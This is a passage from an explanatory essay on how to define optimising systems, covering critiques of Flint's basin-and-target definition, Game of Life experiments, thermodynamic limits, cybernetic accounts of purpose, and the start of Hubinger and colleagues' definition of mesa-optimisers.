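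The contrast is less sharp than Flint suggests. Yudkowsky uses other conditions besides the score, and one of them, that we can still predict the final outcome after disturbing the system, is close to what Flint means by robustness. Flint's account also involves improbability, because it requires the target set to be small. If the bottom of the valley makes up a thousandth of the places where the ball could start, a ball dropped at random has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting there. That probability corresponds to about 10 bits on Yudkowsky's scale if the random drop is the default.

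A preference ordering can also represent a goal with no end point, which a target set can't easily do. Commenters pressed Flint on this difference. The one who had asked about "towards" gave the example of travelling as fast as possible. Whatever speed you reach, you would rather go faster, so no set of speeds can serve as the target. The goal of the person making money is similar because, as Flint notes in the essay, a bank balance has no upper limit. The commenter proposed keeping the perturbations but replacing the target set with a utility function that the system robustly increases.

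Flint first replied that we could then make up an ordering to fit anything, so every system would be an optimising system. He wanted the definition to pick out systems that "get back on track" when someone pushes them. The commenter answered with the rock in the empty universe. If we move the rock, it stays in its new place, so only an ordering that ranks all positions equally would make it an optimiser, and that ordering is as trivial as a target set containing every position. This persuaded Flint that a version with an ordering might be possible. It would need a measure of how tightly the ordering constrains what the system does, so that a ranking with everything tied scores zero and one that only favours high entropy scores very little. He asked whether anyone knew of such a measure that would also work for a traveller who always wants to go faster.

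## Does the verdict depend on how the system is described?

To apply Flint's definition, an observer first has to decide what belongs to the system and where it may start, which states to count as possible, and which of those states to call the target. Two people watching the same objects could choose differently and so disagree about whether they are looking at an optimising system.

### Where does the system end?

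A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory made the most detailed criticism of this kind, in comments that a colleague posted under *The ground of optimization*. She objects that Flint gives no rule for choosing the basin of attraction, and argues that describing the systems differently reverses several of his verdicts.

Flint doesn't count the capped bottle of water as an optimising system because the water starts and ends in the same set of positions. One objection is that the basin could also include positions outside the bottle. Suppose the bottle stands in a sealed room and has a special cap that lets water molecules in but not out. Molecules in the room bounce around until they hit the cap, so eventually all of them will be inside. This is an optimising system if the basin includes positions in the room, but not if it includes only those in the bottle, as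 Flint's does, even though the molecules behave the same way in both cases.

The example is less damaging than it looks, because the target and the system's behaviour determine the basin. The basin contains every configuration from which the system tends towards the target, and we have to find out which ones those are from how the system behaves. With the one-way cap, they include water anywhere in the room, so an observer who considers only the inside of the bottle misses most of the basin. With an ordinary cap, they include only water that is already in the bottle. The two bottles therefore get different verdicts because they have different caps. (A real one-way cap would need a power source, since it would be compressing vapour, but that doesn't affect the argument.) The researcher reaches a similar view, suggesting that we always choose a basin larger than the target and let the system's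 behaviour settle the matter.

She does better with the satellite. Flint asks whether it returns to its old orbit after a push, and it doesn't. She instead makes the target a heap of wreckage on the ground. Thin air slows the satellite, so it gradually sinks, and like the ball in the valley, it will still reach the target after any push too weak to make it escape Earth's gravity. The time limit matters, though, because a satellite 400 kilometres up will normally fall within a few years but will still be in orbit next week, and satellites in much higher orbits meet almost no air.

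So far the two verdicts are compatible, since a satellite can have a tendency to fall and no tendency to return to a particular orbit. The system's boundary matters when the satellite has thrusters to hold its position. If we include the thrusters in the system, it tends towards its orbit, and drag is a perturbation that it overcomes. If we leave them out, the satellite tends towards the ground, and each firing is a perturbation that delays the fall. The verdict on the same hardware therefore reverses, from optimising for staying up to optimising for coming down, depending on where we draw the boundary. Yet observers who draw the boundary differently still agree about what will happen, because both expect the satellite to stay up until the fuel runs out.

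The researcher turns billiards into an optimising system by treating friction as a perturbation. Without friction or energy loss in collisions, the balls would keep moving until each one fell into a pocket and stayed there. (A ball could bounce between the same two cushions forever, so she allows a robot to nudge any that get stuck.) Friction interferes with this tendency, but she points out that Flint only requires a system to tend towards its target, not to reach it. A real table would then be optimising for balls in pockets even if no ball ever went in.

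Ignoring friction doesn't reverse Flint's verdict. A system has to keep tending towards its target after a perturbation, and a ball that friction has stopped in the middle of the table no longer tends to go anywhere. A table without friction is a different system. If observers could ignore whatever stops a system for good, a boulder resting on a mountainside would count as tending towards the sea. An easier way to reverse the verdict is to make the target "all the balls at rest", in any positions. Friction eventually stops the balls however we push them, and the states in which they are all at rest are a tiny fraction of their possible states.

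### Which states count?

Flint's suggestion of comparing the size of the target set with the size of the basin can be turned into a score by taking a logarithm:

degree = log₂(number of states in the basin ÷ number of states in the target).

A system scores 1 bit if its target is half the size of its basin. A commenter wondered whether a system would still count if its target had only one state fewer than the whole configuration space. By this formula it would, but with a low score. The score is 0.19 bits if the basin has eight states and the target has seven, and practically zero if the basin has a million states and the target has one fewer.

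But an observer can raise the score by adding states. Another commenter imagines adding memory to any system and resetting it to zero at every step. The memory can start with any contents but always ends up blank, so each extra bit doubles the size of the basin without changing the target. If the original system is a rock that stays in whichever of eight places we put it, one extra bit increases the basin from eight states to sixteen, while the target still has eight.

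| System | States in the basin | States in the target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 8 | 8 | 0 bits |
| Rock and 64 bits of memory | about 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 8 | 64 bits |
| Rock and 1,024 bits of memory | about 1.4 × 10³⁰⁹ | 8 | 1,024 bits |

For comparison, someone who sorts shuffled packs of cards into one fixed order scores about 226 bits.

The commenter also gives a less artificial example, a program that repeatedly sets a 64-bit variable to 0, which scores 64 bits. A program that searches for a 64-bit answer can't score higher on the variable that holds its estimate, however hard the problem, because that variable has only 2⁶⁴ possible starting values. Setting a variable to 0 therefore counts as at least as much optimisation as finding a 64-bit answer to a very hard problem.

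Imaginary memory is easy to rule out, since Flint requires configurations to be physical states. If the rock's box does contain a chip that wipes itself, the system tends towards blank memory, and the tendency is robust, because anything we write on the chip will disappear. But it would be a mistake to attribute this tendency to the rock. The rock and the chip don't affect each other, so we can score them separately, with 0 bits for the rock and 64 for the chip.

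Separate scores don't explain why erasing a number should rank alongside solving a problem. The commenter suggests also considering how many other optimising systems would have the same target set. This might help, since it is easy to build systems that end up blank and much harder to build ones that end up at the solution to a hard problem. The commenter also proposes requiring the simplest adequate configuration space, but people with different standards of simplicity could still choose different spaces. Ideally their scores would never differ by more than a fixed amount, as with Kolmogorov complexity when two people use different programming languages, but the commenter suspects that such a bound may be impossible.

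There is no natural way to count physical states either. More than 99% of the numbers between 0 and 10 that a computer can store in the usual 64-bit floating-point format are below 1. A basin running from 0 to 1 is therefore a tenth of that range if we measure length, and nearly all of it if we count the storable numbers.

### Can anything be a target?

Anyone can still declare a trajectory's exact outcome to be its target. *Defining optimization* compares this to the argument that any series of choices maximises some utility function. Dovetail doesn't think the idea is a serious threat, but expects a good definition to deal with it. Flint's definition does, because it requires a system to reach its target again after a disturbance, and the billiard balls don't return to the same exact outcome.

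Requiring a system to reach its target despite perturbations rules out most exact outcomes, but many uninteresting targets still qualify, including the huge black hole in a galaxy. Flint adds that placing a large planet near several small ones would also create an optimising system, provided they eventually merge. A commenter gives the example of an unevenly heated metal bar. Heat spreads through the bar until its temperature is the same everywhere, even if we warm one end along the way. The bar is also more robust than an AI in one respect, since it still conducts heat after losing a tiny piece of metal, while removing a tiny piece of a computer might disable the AI. The commenter notes that even a bottle cap optimises for keeping its shape, because it springs back when we squeeze it.

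How strongly the bar optimises depends on whether we count temperature patterns or arrangements of energy among its atoms. Very few temperature patterns are even, but nearly all the ways to share out the same energy look even from outside. A box of 100 gas molecules shows that the difference can be large. Suppose the target is a roughly equal split, with 40 to 60 molecules in the left half. If we count only how many are on the left, 21 of the 101 possible numbers qualify, which gives a score of 2.3 bits. If we track which molecules are on the left, about 96% of the arrangements qualify, and the score is 0.05 bits.

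Flint counts detailed arrangements when he says the universe hardly optimises for disorder. The commenter who proposed the bar prefers coarser states, because those are what people care about. The Johns Hopkins researcher would ignore the relative sizes of the basin and the target, and argues that a system is a strong optimiser if it has moved nearly everything in its basin into its target. But a system could then be rated highly just because its target is easy to reach.

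The choice of target also affects the common claim that natural selection optimised for intelligence. The researcher describes life on a planet as an optimising system whose target is any community of living things in which the kinds and numbers stay roughly stable. Many such communities are possible, with or without intelligent animals. She concludes that the claim isn't quite right, since life merely settled into one stable arrangement that included intelligence.

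Another commenter thinks the verdict depends mostly on whether the target seems like a natural class of states to the observer, which depends on what the observer has seen before. People then build systems around the classes that seem natural to them, and those systems make the same classes seem natural to others. This could be a problem for anyone inspecting an AI system. The commenter with the metal bar imagines discovering that a program keeps the average size of its network's weights near a certain value, and also stabilises something more complicated that looks like a sub-goal. Both fit Flint's definition, so it can't be used to decide which one to worry about.

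### Would a ranking work better than a target set?

A preference ordering does not require anyone to decide where the target ends. The traveller who always wants to go faster has no destination, but a higher speed always ranks above a lower one.

The same difficulty came up in a discussion of mild optimisation, where an AI settles for a result that is good enough. One participant wanted to be able to call something a dog-maximiser even if it doesn't reliably reach the maximum number of dogs. Suppose there is room for 1,000 dogs and a system always produces 999. It fails if the target is exactly 1,000 but succeeds if the target is at least 990. Ranking outcomes by the number of dogs avoids this jump, because 999 is just below the top. Kosoy, in a review of Flint's essay, also considers a graded scale more natural for agents than a division into good and bad states.

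Flint worries that an observer could always invent a ranking to fit. Although this isn't possible for the rock, which never moves up any ranking, or for a system that keeps returning to the same state, because a state can't rank above itself, it is possible for a great many other systems. For example, suppose an object drifts through empty space in a straight line at a constant velocity v, and we rank its states by x × v, where x is its position along the line. The position changes by v each second, so the product rises by v² each second, whichever way the object is moving.

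For example, if an object is at 10 metres with a velocity of −2 metres per second, the product of its position and velocity is −20. After five seconds the object is at 0 and the product is 0, and after ten seconds it is at −10 and the product is 20. If we then push it so that its velocity becomes 3, the product drops to −30 and immediately starts to rise again, by 9 every second. The product recovers like this after every push that doesn't stop the object completely, even though the object is only drifting.

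Flint considered requiring the ranking to have a compact description, or at least a more compact one than competing explanations of the system, but he found this risky. The drifting object is a reason for caution, since its ranking, x × v, is about as compact as a ranking can be and would meet the first requirement. The second would exclude the object, because "it moves at a constant velocity" is just as short and predicts much more. But Yudkowsky's condition about descriptions without goals relies on a similar comparison, and Filan's buggy chess program is a problem for both.

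Flint's other idea was to measure how tightly the ranking constrains the system. A flat ranking would score zero, and one that favours disorder would score very low. He couldn't use the size or sharpness of the ranking's peak, because the traveller's ranking has no peak, and a measure based on peaks would bring back the idea of a destination.

Yudkowsky's optimisation power comes close to what Flint was asking for. If the ranking is flat, meaning all outcomes tie, the score is 0 bits. A system that drifts into disorder does no better than a typical random draw, and the traveller's score rises with each increase in speed. However, the observer now has to choose a default distribution, which may be no easier than choosing a target. The drifting object also remains a problem, because its ranking is far from flat.

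### Optimisation in a fully specified world

In October 2021, Vika and Kumar tried out Flint's ideas in Conway's Game of Life, where nobody can dispute what the possible states are. The game takes place on an infinite grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead.

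The observer still has to make choices, but must state them. The system is a finite pattern, p. Its surroundings are another pattern, called a context, and a "mask" specifies which cells of the context p replaces, by default p's live cells and a border one cell wide. The target is a set of patterns, P. Vika and Kumar call p robust for P within a set of contexts C if the board eventually reaches a state in P when p is put into any context in C. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this holds.

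Nobody interferes once the game is running. To test whether a pattern can survive being hit after 50 steps, we choose a context that already contains something on course to hit it then. The disturbance follows the same rules as everything else, though one co-author concedes in the comments that this method probably can't represent some outside interventions.

Vika and Kumar match four of Flint's examples with patterns in the game:

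| Flint's example | Pattern | Behaviour | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Block | A square of four live cells that stays as it is | No |
| Satellite | Glider | Travels diagonally, and doesn't return to its path after a collision | No |
| Ball in a valley | Eater | Destroys gliders that arrive along the right path, and ends up alone on the board | Yes |
| Ball with a robot | Mobile eater (hypothetical) | Would move around looking for patterns to consume | Yes |

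The verdict on the block is debatable. If we delete any one of its cells, the next step restores it. At least five patterns therefore lead to the same block, which gives about 2.3 bits on the measure based on Flint's suggestion. But the block doesn't recover when we add a live cell beside it, and most random changes that overlap it will probably destroy it.

Vika and Kumar originally also included "death" among the optimising systems. A commenter objected that death is too large a target because there are so many ways to be dead. One of the pair replied that they had meant a single state, the completely empty board, and that its basin was every board without groups of more than three live cells. (The limit should be two, since three live cells in a row alternate between a horizontal and a vertical line forever.) The reply answers the objection for the empty board, but its author agreed that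 death in the ordinary sense might be too large a target.

They withdrew the example for a different reason. Small groups of doomed cells also vanish from the empty areas around any other finite pattern. If that makes the empty board an optimising system, every finite pattern is one too, which Vika and Kumar thought wasn't very interesting. The commenter was happy to accept this. If two planets 20 light years away are about to collide, the universe tends towards that collision whatever people do on Earth. We can still study the planets and the people separately, because neither can affect the other in time. We can also treat an empty region of the board as one optimising system and a distant eater as another, just as we can separate the rock from the chip that wipes itself.

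Even in this world, Vika and Kumar couldn't settle how to measure the size of a target or a set of contexts. They considered counting the patterns, averaging the number of live cells or the area the patterns cover, and using the length of the shortest program that describes the whole set, but none of these seemed clearly correct.

The choice of measure also affects whether a pattern is retargetable. A glider gun sends out a stream of gliders, and after a quarter turn it fires them into a different quarter of the board. Vika and Kumar count the turn as a small change because it has a short description, although it alters many cells. A Turing machine (a simple general-purpose computer) inside the game is retargetable by all the measures they considered, since changing the input on its tape changes what it computes. They suspect such patterns can't easily be robust as well, because a stray disturbance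 could also change the tape.

Robust patterns are rare in any case. According to a commenter who knows the game well, changing a single cell typically makes the whole pattern disintegrate. It was still an open problem whether any pattern could recover no matter which single cell was changed.

### Physicists have the same problem with entropy

The entropy of a gas is roughly the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that fit a large-scale description of it, so it depends on which description we use. Suppose a box has a partition down the middle and gas at the same temperature and pressure on both sides. Removing the partition leaves the entropy unchanged if both sides contain the same gas, but raises it by one bit per molecule if they contain different gases. If the gases differ so slightly that only one physicist has an instrument that can tell them apart, she will calculate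 an increase and her colleagues won't. Each answer is right for what that person can do with the box, because only someone who can distinguish the gases could get useful work out of letting them mix.

Entropy is still useful because physicists who agree on the description get the same answer, and the same is true of optimising systems. Observers cannot reach whatever verdict they like, because describing an ordinary cap differently does not make it draw water into a bottle, and describing a real billiard table differently does not make it keep sending balls towards its pockets. Once people have agreed on the boundary, the states, the target, the kinds of perturbation and the time limit, they can disturb the system and see what it does. An engineer can test the claim that a satellite will return to its orbit as long as it has fuel, but "this satellite is an optimising system" has no definite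 meaning until someone adds those details.

Comparing how strongly two systems optimise needs more care, because the scores can change with how we count states, even when everyone agrees on the target. We can use the same list of states for two robots tidying the same room. But there is no obvious list for comparing a robot with a tree, so it isn't clear what it would mean to say that one optimises twice as strongly as the other.

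## Is an optimising system more than an attractor?

Once people have agreed on how to describe a system, they can test whether it tends towards a target set of states from many starting points. Mathematicians call such a set an attractor. In a review of *The ground of optimization*, Kosoy argues that Flint has restated this definition, so the value of his essay has to come from its applications. Flint partly agrees. He describes his concept as very close to a dynamical system with one or more attractors, and he matches the terms of the two vocabularies.

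### Attractors, basins and limit cycles

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time by a rule that depends on that state. An attractor is a set of states that the system tends towards from many starting points and stays near after a slight disturbance. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares the states that lead to an attractor to the land around a river, where all the surface water flows towards the lowest point.

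The simplest attractor is a single state, or fixed point, such as the square root of two for Flint's program. An attractor can also be a loop that the system repeats, called a limit cycle, as in a pendulum clock. On each swing, friction removes a share of the pendulum's energy, say 10%, and the clock's mechanism adds a fixed amount, say 1 unit. A pendulum with 10 units of energy then stays at 10. If a knock raises the energy to 20, it falls to 19, then 18.1, and eventually returns to about 10. A weak swing gains more energy than it loses and builds up, as long as it is strong enough to work the mechanism.

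Flint's example of an undisturbed satellite in orbit is not a limit cycle, because other closed orbits lie beside the satellite's own and none of them attracts it. A satellite 400 kilometres up takes about 92.5 minutes to orbit the Earth. If a push raises its average altitude by 10 kilometres, every later lap takes about 12 seconds longer, assuming no air resistance. After a month, the satellite will be a lap behind where it would have been.

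The satellite also helps with a question Flint leaves open. Mathematicians call a model well-posed if it has exactly one solution, which changes only gradually as the starting conditions change. Flint suspects that the requirement of gradual change is related to robustness but isn't the same. The satellite meets this requirement, since a small push has small effects at first, but it isn't robust, because a robust system has to undo those effects and the satellite never does.

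Flint was also unsure whether mathematicians study systems that settle in some respects and not others. For instance, a ball in a valley always ends up at the bottom, but it can come to rest in any orientation. Kosoy replied that studying such systems is completely standard. An attractor can be a whole surface in the space of states, and here it contains every state in which the ball lies at the bottom, whatever its orientation.

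### Is the clause about perturbations redundant?

Flint requires a system to reach its target from anywhere in the basin and to keep tending towards it despite perturbations. Kosoy thinks the second requirement follows from the first. If every state in the basin leads to the target, a system pushed from one of these states to another will still get there, because it will carry on as if it had started from the new state, as the square-root program did. Flint doesn't expect a system to recover from a push that takes it out of the basin.

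Flint's billiard ball example supports Kosoy's point. Flint excludes the balls because moving one changes where they all stop. But they also stop in different places if they start in slightly different positions, so they already fail the first requirement.

So Kosoy is right about a single push, but repeated pushes are more complicated. Suppose the program uses Flint's step size of 0.001, and someone adds 0.01 to the estimate after every step. The program would correct one such change, but repeated changes hold the estimate at about 1.83, where each correction cancels the push. The estimate never leaves the basin and would return to 1.414 if the pushes stopped. Whether it still "tends towards" 1.414 while they continue depends on what we mean by a tendency.

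Subtracting 0.01 at each step has a worse effect. When the estimate is between 0 and 1.414, the program can raise it by at most about 0.0044 per step, so the repeated subtraction carries it below zero, and it settles near −1.83. Control engineers have a theory of how far a system strays under disturbances that never stop, and that theory requires knowing more than which starting points lead to the target.

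A perturbation can also change the rule by which the system moves. Close to the square root of two, each step of the program multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 16η, where η is the step size. The error shrinks if η is between 0 and 0.125, but with a larger step size the program overshoots by more each time. The program can therefore still converge after many changes to its step size. We could not learn this by trying different starting estimates with the step size fixed at 0.001.

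So the clause about perturbations adds something if the state is only the estimate. But Flint says to treat the whole computer as the system. The step size is then part of the state, since it is stored in memory, and changing it just moves the system to a different state, which may or may not be in the basin. Kosoy's objection is therefore strongest against the version of the definition that Flint recommends.

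In one respect, Flint's definition requires slightly less than the standard definition of an attractor. A clockwork sentry that walks clockwise round a circular wall and stops at the gate will end up there wherever we put it, so it meets Flint's definition. But if we nudge it one step past the gate, it walks all the way round again. The gate is therefore not an attractor in the usual sense, which requires the sentry to stay near it after a slight disturbance.

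The clause is still useful in practice because it suggests a test. We can knock down a wall and see whether the builders put it back, even though we can't list every arrangement of people and timber that will lead to a house.

### Can an isolated system have an attractor?

A more serious difficulty comes from physics. Flint defines optimising systems as physically closed, and wants their configurations to be physical states. A full description of a gas's state lists the position and momentum of every particle, and each possible list is a point in a space of states. As the states in a region of this space change over time, the region may stretch and bend, but by Liouville's theorem its volume stays the same.

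The simplest case is one particle moving freely along a line. Suppose its mass is 1 kilogram, its position is between 0 and 1 metre, and its velocity is between 0 and 1 metre per second. On a graph of position against momentum, these possibilities fill a square with an area of 1. Ten seconds later, the slowest possible particle has hardly moved and the fastest has travelled 10 metres, so the square has become a slanted strip. The strip spans 11 metres, but at any given velocity it is still 1 metre wide, so its area is still 1.

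The general proof is short. In classical mechanics, a particle's position q changes at the rate ∂H/∂p and its momentum p changes at the rate −∂H/∂q, where H is the total energy. The region therefore expands at the rate

∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q = 0,

and the same cancellation occurs for every particle.

If every state in a basin led to the target set, the target set would need at least as much volume as the basin, but Flint requires it to be smaller. So if we count microscopic states, no isolated system meets his definition.

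A commenter on Flint's essay reached the same conclusion from the fact that entropy tends to increase. The commenter considered a mushroom growing in a sealed box of soil, air and fungal spores, because someone might defend the tree by pointing out that it takes in sunlight and gives off heat. Entropy increases as the mushroom grows, so the atoms can form a grown mushroom and its surroundings in vastly more ways than they could form soil with unused nutrients. The target is therefore larger than the set of starting points.

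Flint's definition compares the target with the basin, so it doesn't matter that full-grown trees are very rare among all the ways to arrange the atoms in his sealed region. A haze of gas is one of those arrangements, but it isn't in the basin because no tree will grow from it.

### Where does the disorder go?

The solution is to define the target by a few variables and let disorder increase in the others. As a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley, the range of its possible positions and velocities narrows. Meanwhile, friction turns its energy into heat, which gives the molecules of the ground and the air many more ways to move.

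The second effect is far larger than the first. Suppose a 1-kilogram ball starts somewhere in a valley 100 metres square, descends 10 metres and stops within a particular square millimetre. Its position has narrowed by about 33 bits, but at room temperature the 98 joules of heat released by its descent add about 3 × 10²² bits of disorder. In principle, someone who knew the exact motion of every molecule could still work out where the ball began.

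Textbook models have attractors because they leave out the molecules. If we represent friction as a force per kilogram of −γ times the velocity, any region of the ball's positions and velocities shrinks by a factor of e^(−γt) after a time t. Liouville's theorem doesn't apply to this description because the model treats the ground and the air as outside the system.

*Measuring Optimization Power* has an example with a single bit. A switch will determine whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. We can force it into the safe position, but the two possible starting states must lead to two different final states. A photon of waste heat can carry away the difference:

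| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Switch safe, no photon | Switch safe, no photon |
| Switch unsafe, no photon | Switch safe, photon emitted |

At first we didn't know the position of the switch. Now we know it, but we don't know whether there is a photon. Yudkowsky points out that this is an improvement because we care a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon. Relative to our preferences, entropy has gone down. He argues that if we cared equally about every detail of the universe, the second law of thermodynamics would make optimisation impossible.

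The table also shows why the surroundings have to start in an ordered state. If a photon might already have been present, there would be four possible starting states, which would have to lead to four different final states. Only two of the possible final states have the switch in the safe position, so we could no longer guarantee that the world would be saved. Fuel, a charged battery and a cold night sky are similarly useful because each can take up additional disorder.

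The mushroom can therefore count as a target if we describe the box by the shape of what grows in it, while the extra disorder goes into heat and gases. But someone has to choose that description, so whether the mushroom counts as a target depends on the choice, as it did for a box of gas molecules.

Of Flint's two repairs, power from outside works better than a time limit. A time limit deals with the eventual decay of every house but not with the mushroom, because Liouville's theorem applies from the start. Power from outside helps because a system that exchanges energy with its surroundings isn't isolated, but the waste heat must also be able to leave. Five builders together give off at least 500 watts, which would warm the air in a sealed chamber 10 metres across by about 2°C an hour if the walls absorbed no heat. The Earth gets rid of its heat by sending about twenty infrared photons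 into space for every photon of sunlight it absorbs.

### What does it cost to forget a guess?

Narrowing a computer's possible states also has a minimum price. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated that erasing one random bit must release at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

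An ideal version of the square-root program would reach the same answer from every possible 64-bit estimate. If all the starting estimates are equally likely, the program erases 64 bits, and Landauer's bound requires it to release at least 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is less than the energy of a single photon of red light. The bound is no practical obstacle, because a 10-watt processor uses more than fifty trillion times as much energy in a microsecond.

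If the program always starts at 1.0, it has no random bits to erase and the minimum heat is zero. A program that starts at a random value could also avoid the heat by recording where it started, but the record would contain the 64 random bits, and someone would have to erase it before reusing that memory.

Measuring optimisation by this heat has the same fault as counting states, though it may look objective. The bound depends only on how many possibilities disappear, not on how hard the answer was to find.

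### Purpose as feedback

Flint's essay reminded one commenter of attempts in the 1950s to define purposeful behaviour as robust convergence to a goal. Those attempts drew on *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), in which the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow classified behaviour by what an object does to its surroundings and ignored how it works inside. Andrew Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the article to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

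They first divide behaviour into active, where the object supplies the energy, and passive, where the energy comes from outside. This would exclude a ball in a valley, which needs no energy of its own to roll back after a push. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to some other object or event. A torpedo that homes in on its target is purposeful in this sense, but a clock isn't, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its movement has no final condition. Settling into a limit cycle, as a clock does, is therefore not enough to make behaviour purposeful.

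Rosenblueth and his co-authors called purposeful behaviour "teleological" if it is controlled by negative feedback, which means that the object keeps correcting its behaviour according to its distance from the goal. A frog aims before it strikes at a fly, but the strike is too quick to correct. Feedback can also go wrong. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, turn back too sharply and swing more and more widely until it loses the light. They compared this with patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. The square-root program overshoots in the same way as the machine near its target if its step size is above 0.125.

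The article also answers the old objection that science shouldn't talk about goals because a goal would have to act backwards in time. A torpedo responds to its present distance from the ship, so it can have a purpose and still obey ordinary deterministic laws.

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), examined how well a response matches a range of circumstances. For example, a good gunner turns the gun as an aircraft moves, so that it would hit the aircraft on any of its likely courses. The gun and the aircraft must also be able to move independently, since otherwise we couldn't credit the gunner with making them correspond.

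The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could recover even when someone changed its rule. It had four connected units, each with a magnet that swung from side to side. When a magnet swung too far, a switch moved that unit to another of its 25 settings, and this continued until all four magnets settled. When Ashby reversed one of the connections, the homeostat would search the 390,625 combinations of settings for one that made it stable again. If we describe only the magnets, the homeostat does more than have an attractor, because it finds a new rule under which they settle. If we include the switches and the wiring in the state, it is a system with an unusually large basin of attraction.

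### The marble in the bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel developed this approach in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and in lectures in 1977. He called behaviour plastic if it can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it adjusts to changes that could prevent it from reaching the goal. Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives the example of blood in mammals, which is about 90% water. An animal's kidneys remove more water when it drinks, and its muscles release more into the blood when it sweats.

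Plasticity corresponds closely to Flint's wide basin, and persistence to his clause about perturbations. Kosoy's objection therefore applies to Nagel too. If a system would reach its goal from every state in some range, it will also recover from any single push that leaves it within that range.

A marble in a bowl is both plastic and persistent, because it rolls to the bottom from any side and does so again if we knock it. Nagel recognised that if these two properties were enough, almost every process would be goal-directed and the term would be useless. He therefore also required the variables that control the process to be independent, so that any normal value of one could occur with any normal value of the others. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*, considered all three requirements reasonable.

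Nagel illustrated the condition with the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning weights that rise as the engine speeds up and reduce its steam. If we disconnect the governor, its arms can be at any angle whatever the speed of the engine. For the marble, the laws of nature fix the force that pulls it back once we know how far it is from the bottom. But Nagel left it unclear exactly which variables had to be independent. Bedau tries several versions of the condition, along with some related ones, and rejects them all:

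| Condition | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes its length |
| At least two independent forces restore the system | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes |
| The restoring forces also work together | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood |
| The disturbing and restoring forces are independent | Most goal-directed systems fail, because they keep the two in balance |
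| The forces would be independent without the system's own structure | The marble passes, because breaking the bowl also destroys the balance |
| The link between disturbance and response is not simple and direct | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum passes |

Bedau imagines linked pendulums on rubber bands, where a distant waterfall powers an electromagnet and traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature. Nobody would say this contraption had a goal just because it was complicated.

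The 1943 article's distinction between active and passive behaviour does better than these conditions at excluding the marble, because the marble uses only the energy of the push. But the distinction wouldn't be enough by itself either. A candle flame burns its own fuel and recovers its shape after a puff of air, and hardly anyone would say it has a goal.

Bedau concludes that goal-directedness also requires value. He thinks a system that returns to equilibrium is goal-directed only if its behaviour benefits something that has interests, such as a plant, an animal or a person. A marble in a bowl could become part of a goal-directed system if some creature used it as an organ of balance, even though the marble would roll as before. This explains the difference between the marble and the kidneys, but is an awkward account of optimisation. A robot that went on mowing a lawn after its owners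 had died might benefit nobody, yet it would steer round obstacles just as well.

Long before Flint's essay, then, this debate had shown that we can describe recovery towards a goal without assuming a mind or a cause in the future. It had also shown that such recovery doesn't distinguish a woodpecker hunting for grubs from a marble in a bowl. Flint responds to the second result by counting the marble as an optimising system, a response that Bedau calls radical. Nagel's worry that the label would then cover almost everything is less serious for Flint, who cares mainly about how robust a system is. But he would need a way to compare robustness across very different systems, and he doesn't have one.

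Nagel was also unsure that the distinction always has an objective basis. In a passage that Suppes quotes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel recalls that people before Newton thought falling bodies and rising smoke were heading for their natural places. He leaves open whether we might often classify the same system differently from another perspective.

### Goals that do not exist

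The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different problem in 1959. If purposeful behaviour must bring an object into some relation with another object, the other object must exist. But a cat can wait for a mouse at a hole that no mouse uses any more, and people can search for things that were never there.

This objection, as worded, doesn't apply to Flint's definition, because his target is a set of possible states, so a house doesn't have to exist when the builders start work. But the cat and the empty hole have no tendency to end up in a state where the cat has caught a mouse, so they are not an optimising system with that target. We can use Flint's definition to work out what a whole system is likely to bring about, but not what the cat is trying to do, or that Alice was trying to create paintings when she pressed the button that destroyed them.

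More recently, the biologist Daniel McShea revived persistence and plasticity and tried to explain where they come from. In *Upper-directed systems* (2012), he argues that a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger structure that directs it in a general way without fixing every movement. A bacterium may drift off course, but the chemicals spreading from its food still surround it and can guide it back. A torpedo can follow the sound of a ship in much the same way.

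This agrees with Flint's view that we should look at the whole system, since the guidance comes from outside the thing that moves. It also explains why recovery is possible from so many places. But a bowl also surrounds a marble and directs it to the bottom, so outside guidance alone doesn't solve the problem that Nagel's third condition was meant to solve.

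## Must an optimiser search internally?

Flint and Nagel both judge a system by how it behaves. Hubinger and colleagues instead judge it by what happens inside, as Filan had wanted. In their 2019 definition, an optimiser searches internally through a set of options for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents.

Requiring an optimiser to search internally excludes the marble in the bowl, because a marble has no options to compare. It also excludes trees, thermostats and livers. A route planner still counts as an optimiser because it compares possible routes by their length, and so does gradient descent, because it searches through possible values of its estimate.

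### Base optimisers and mesa-optimisers

The definition is meant for machine learning, where two optimisers may be at work. The base optimiser is the training algorithm, which searches through possible settings of a network's parameters and scores them on a base objective. If the resulting network also searches, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion it uses to score its options is its mesa-objective. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because this optimiser sits a level below the training algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues stress that the mesa-optimiser is the network itself, running a search algorithm, rather than a smaller agent inside it.

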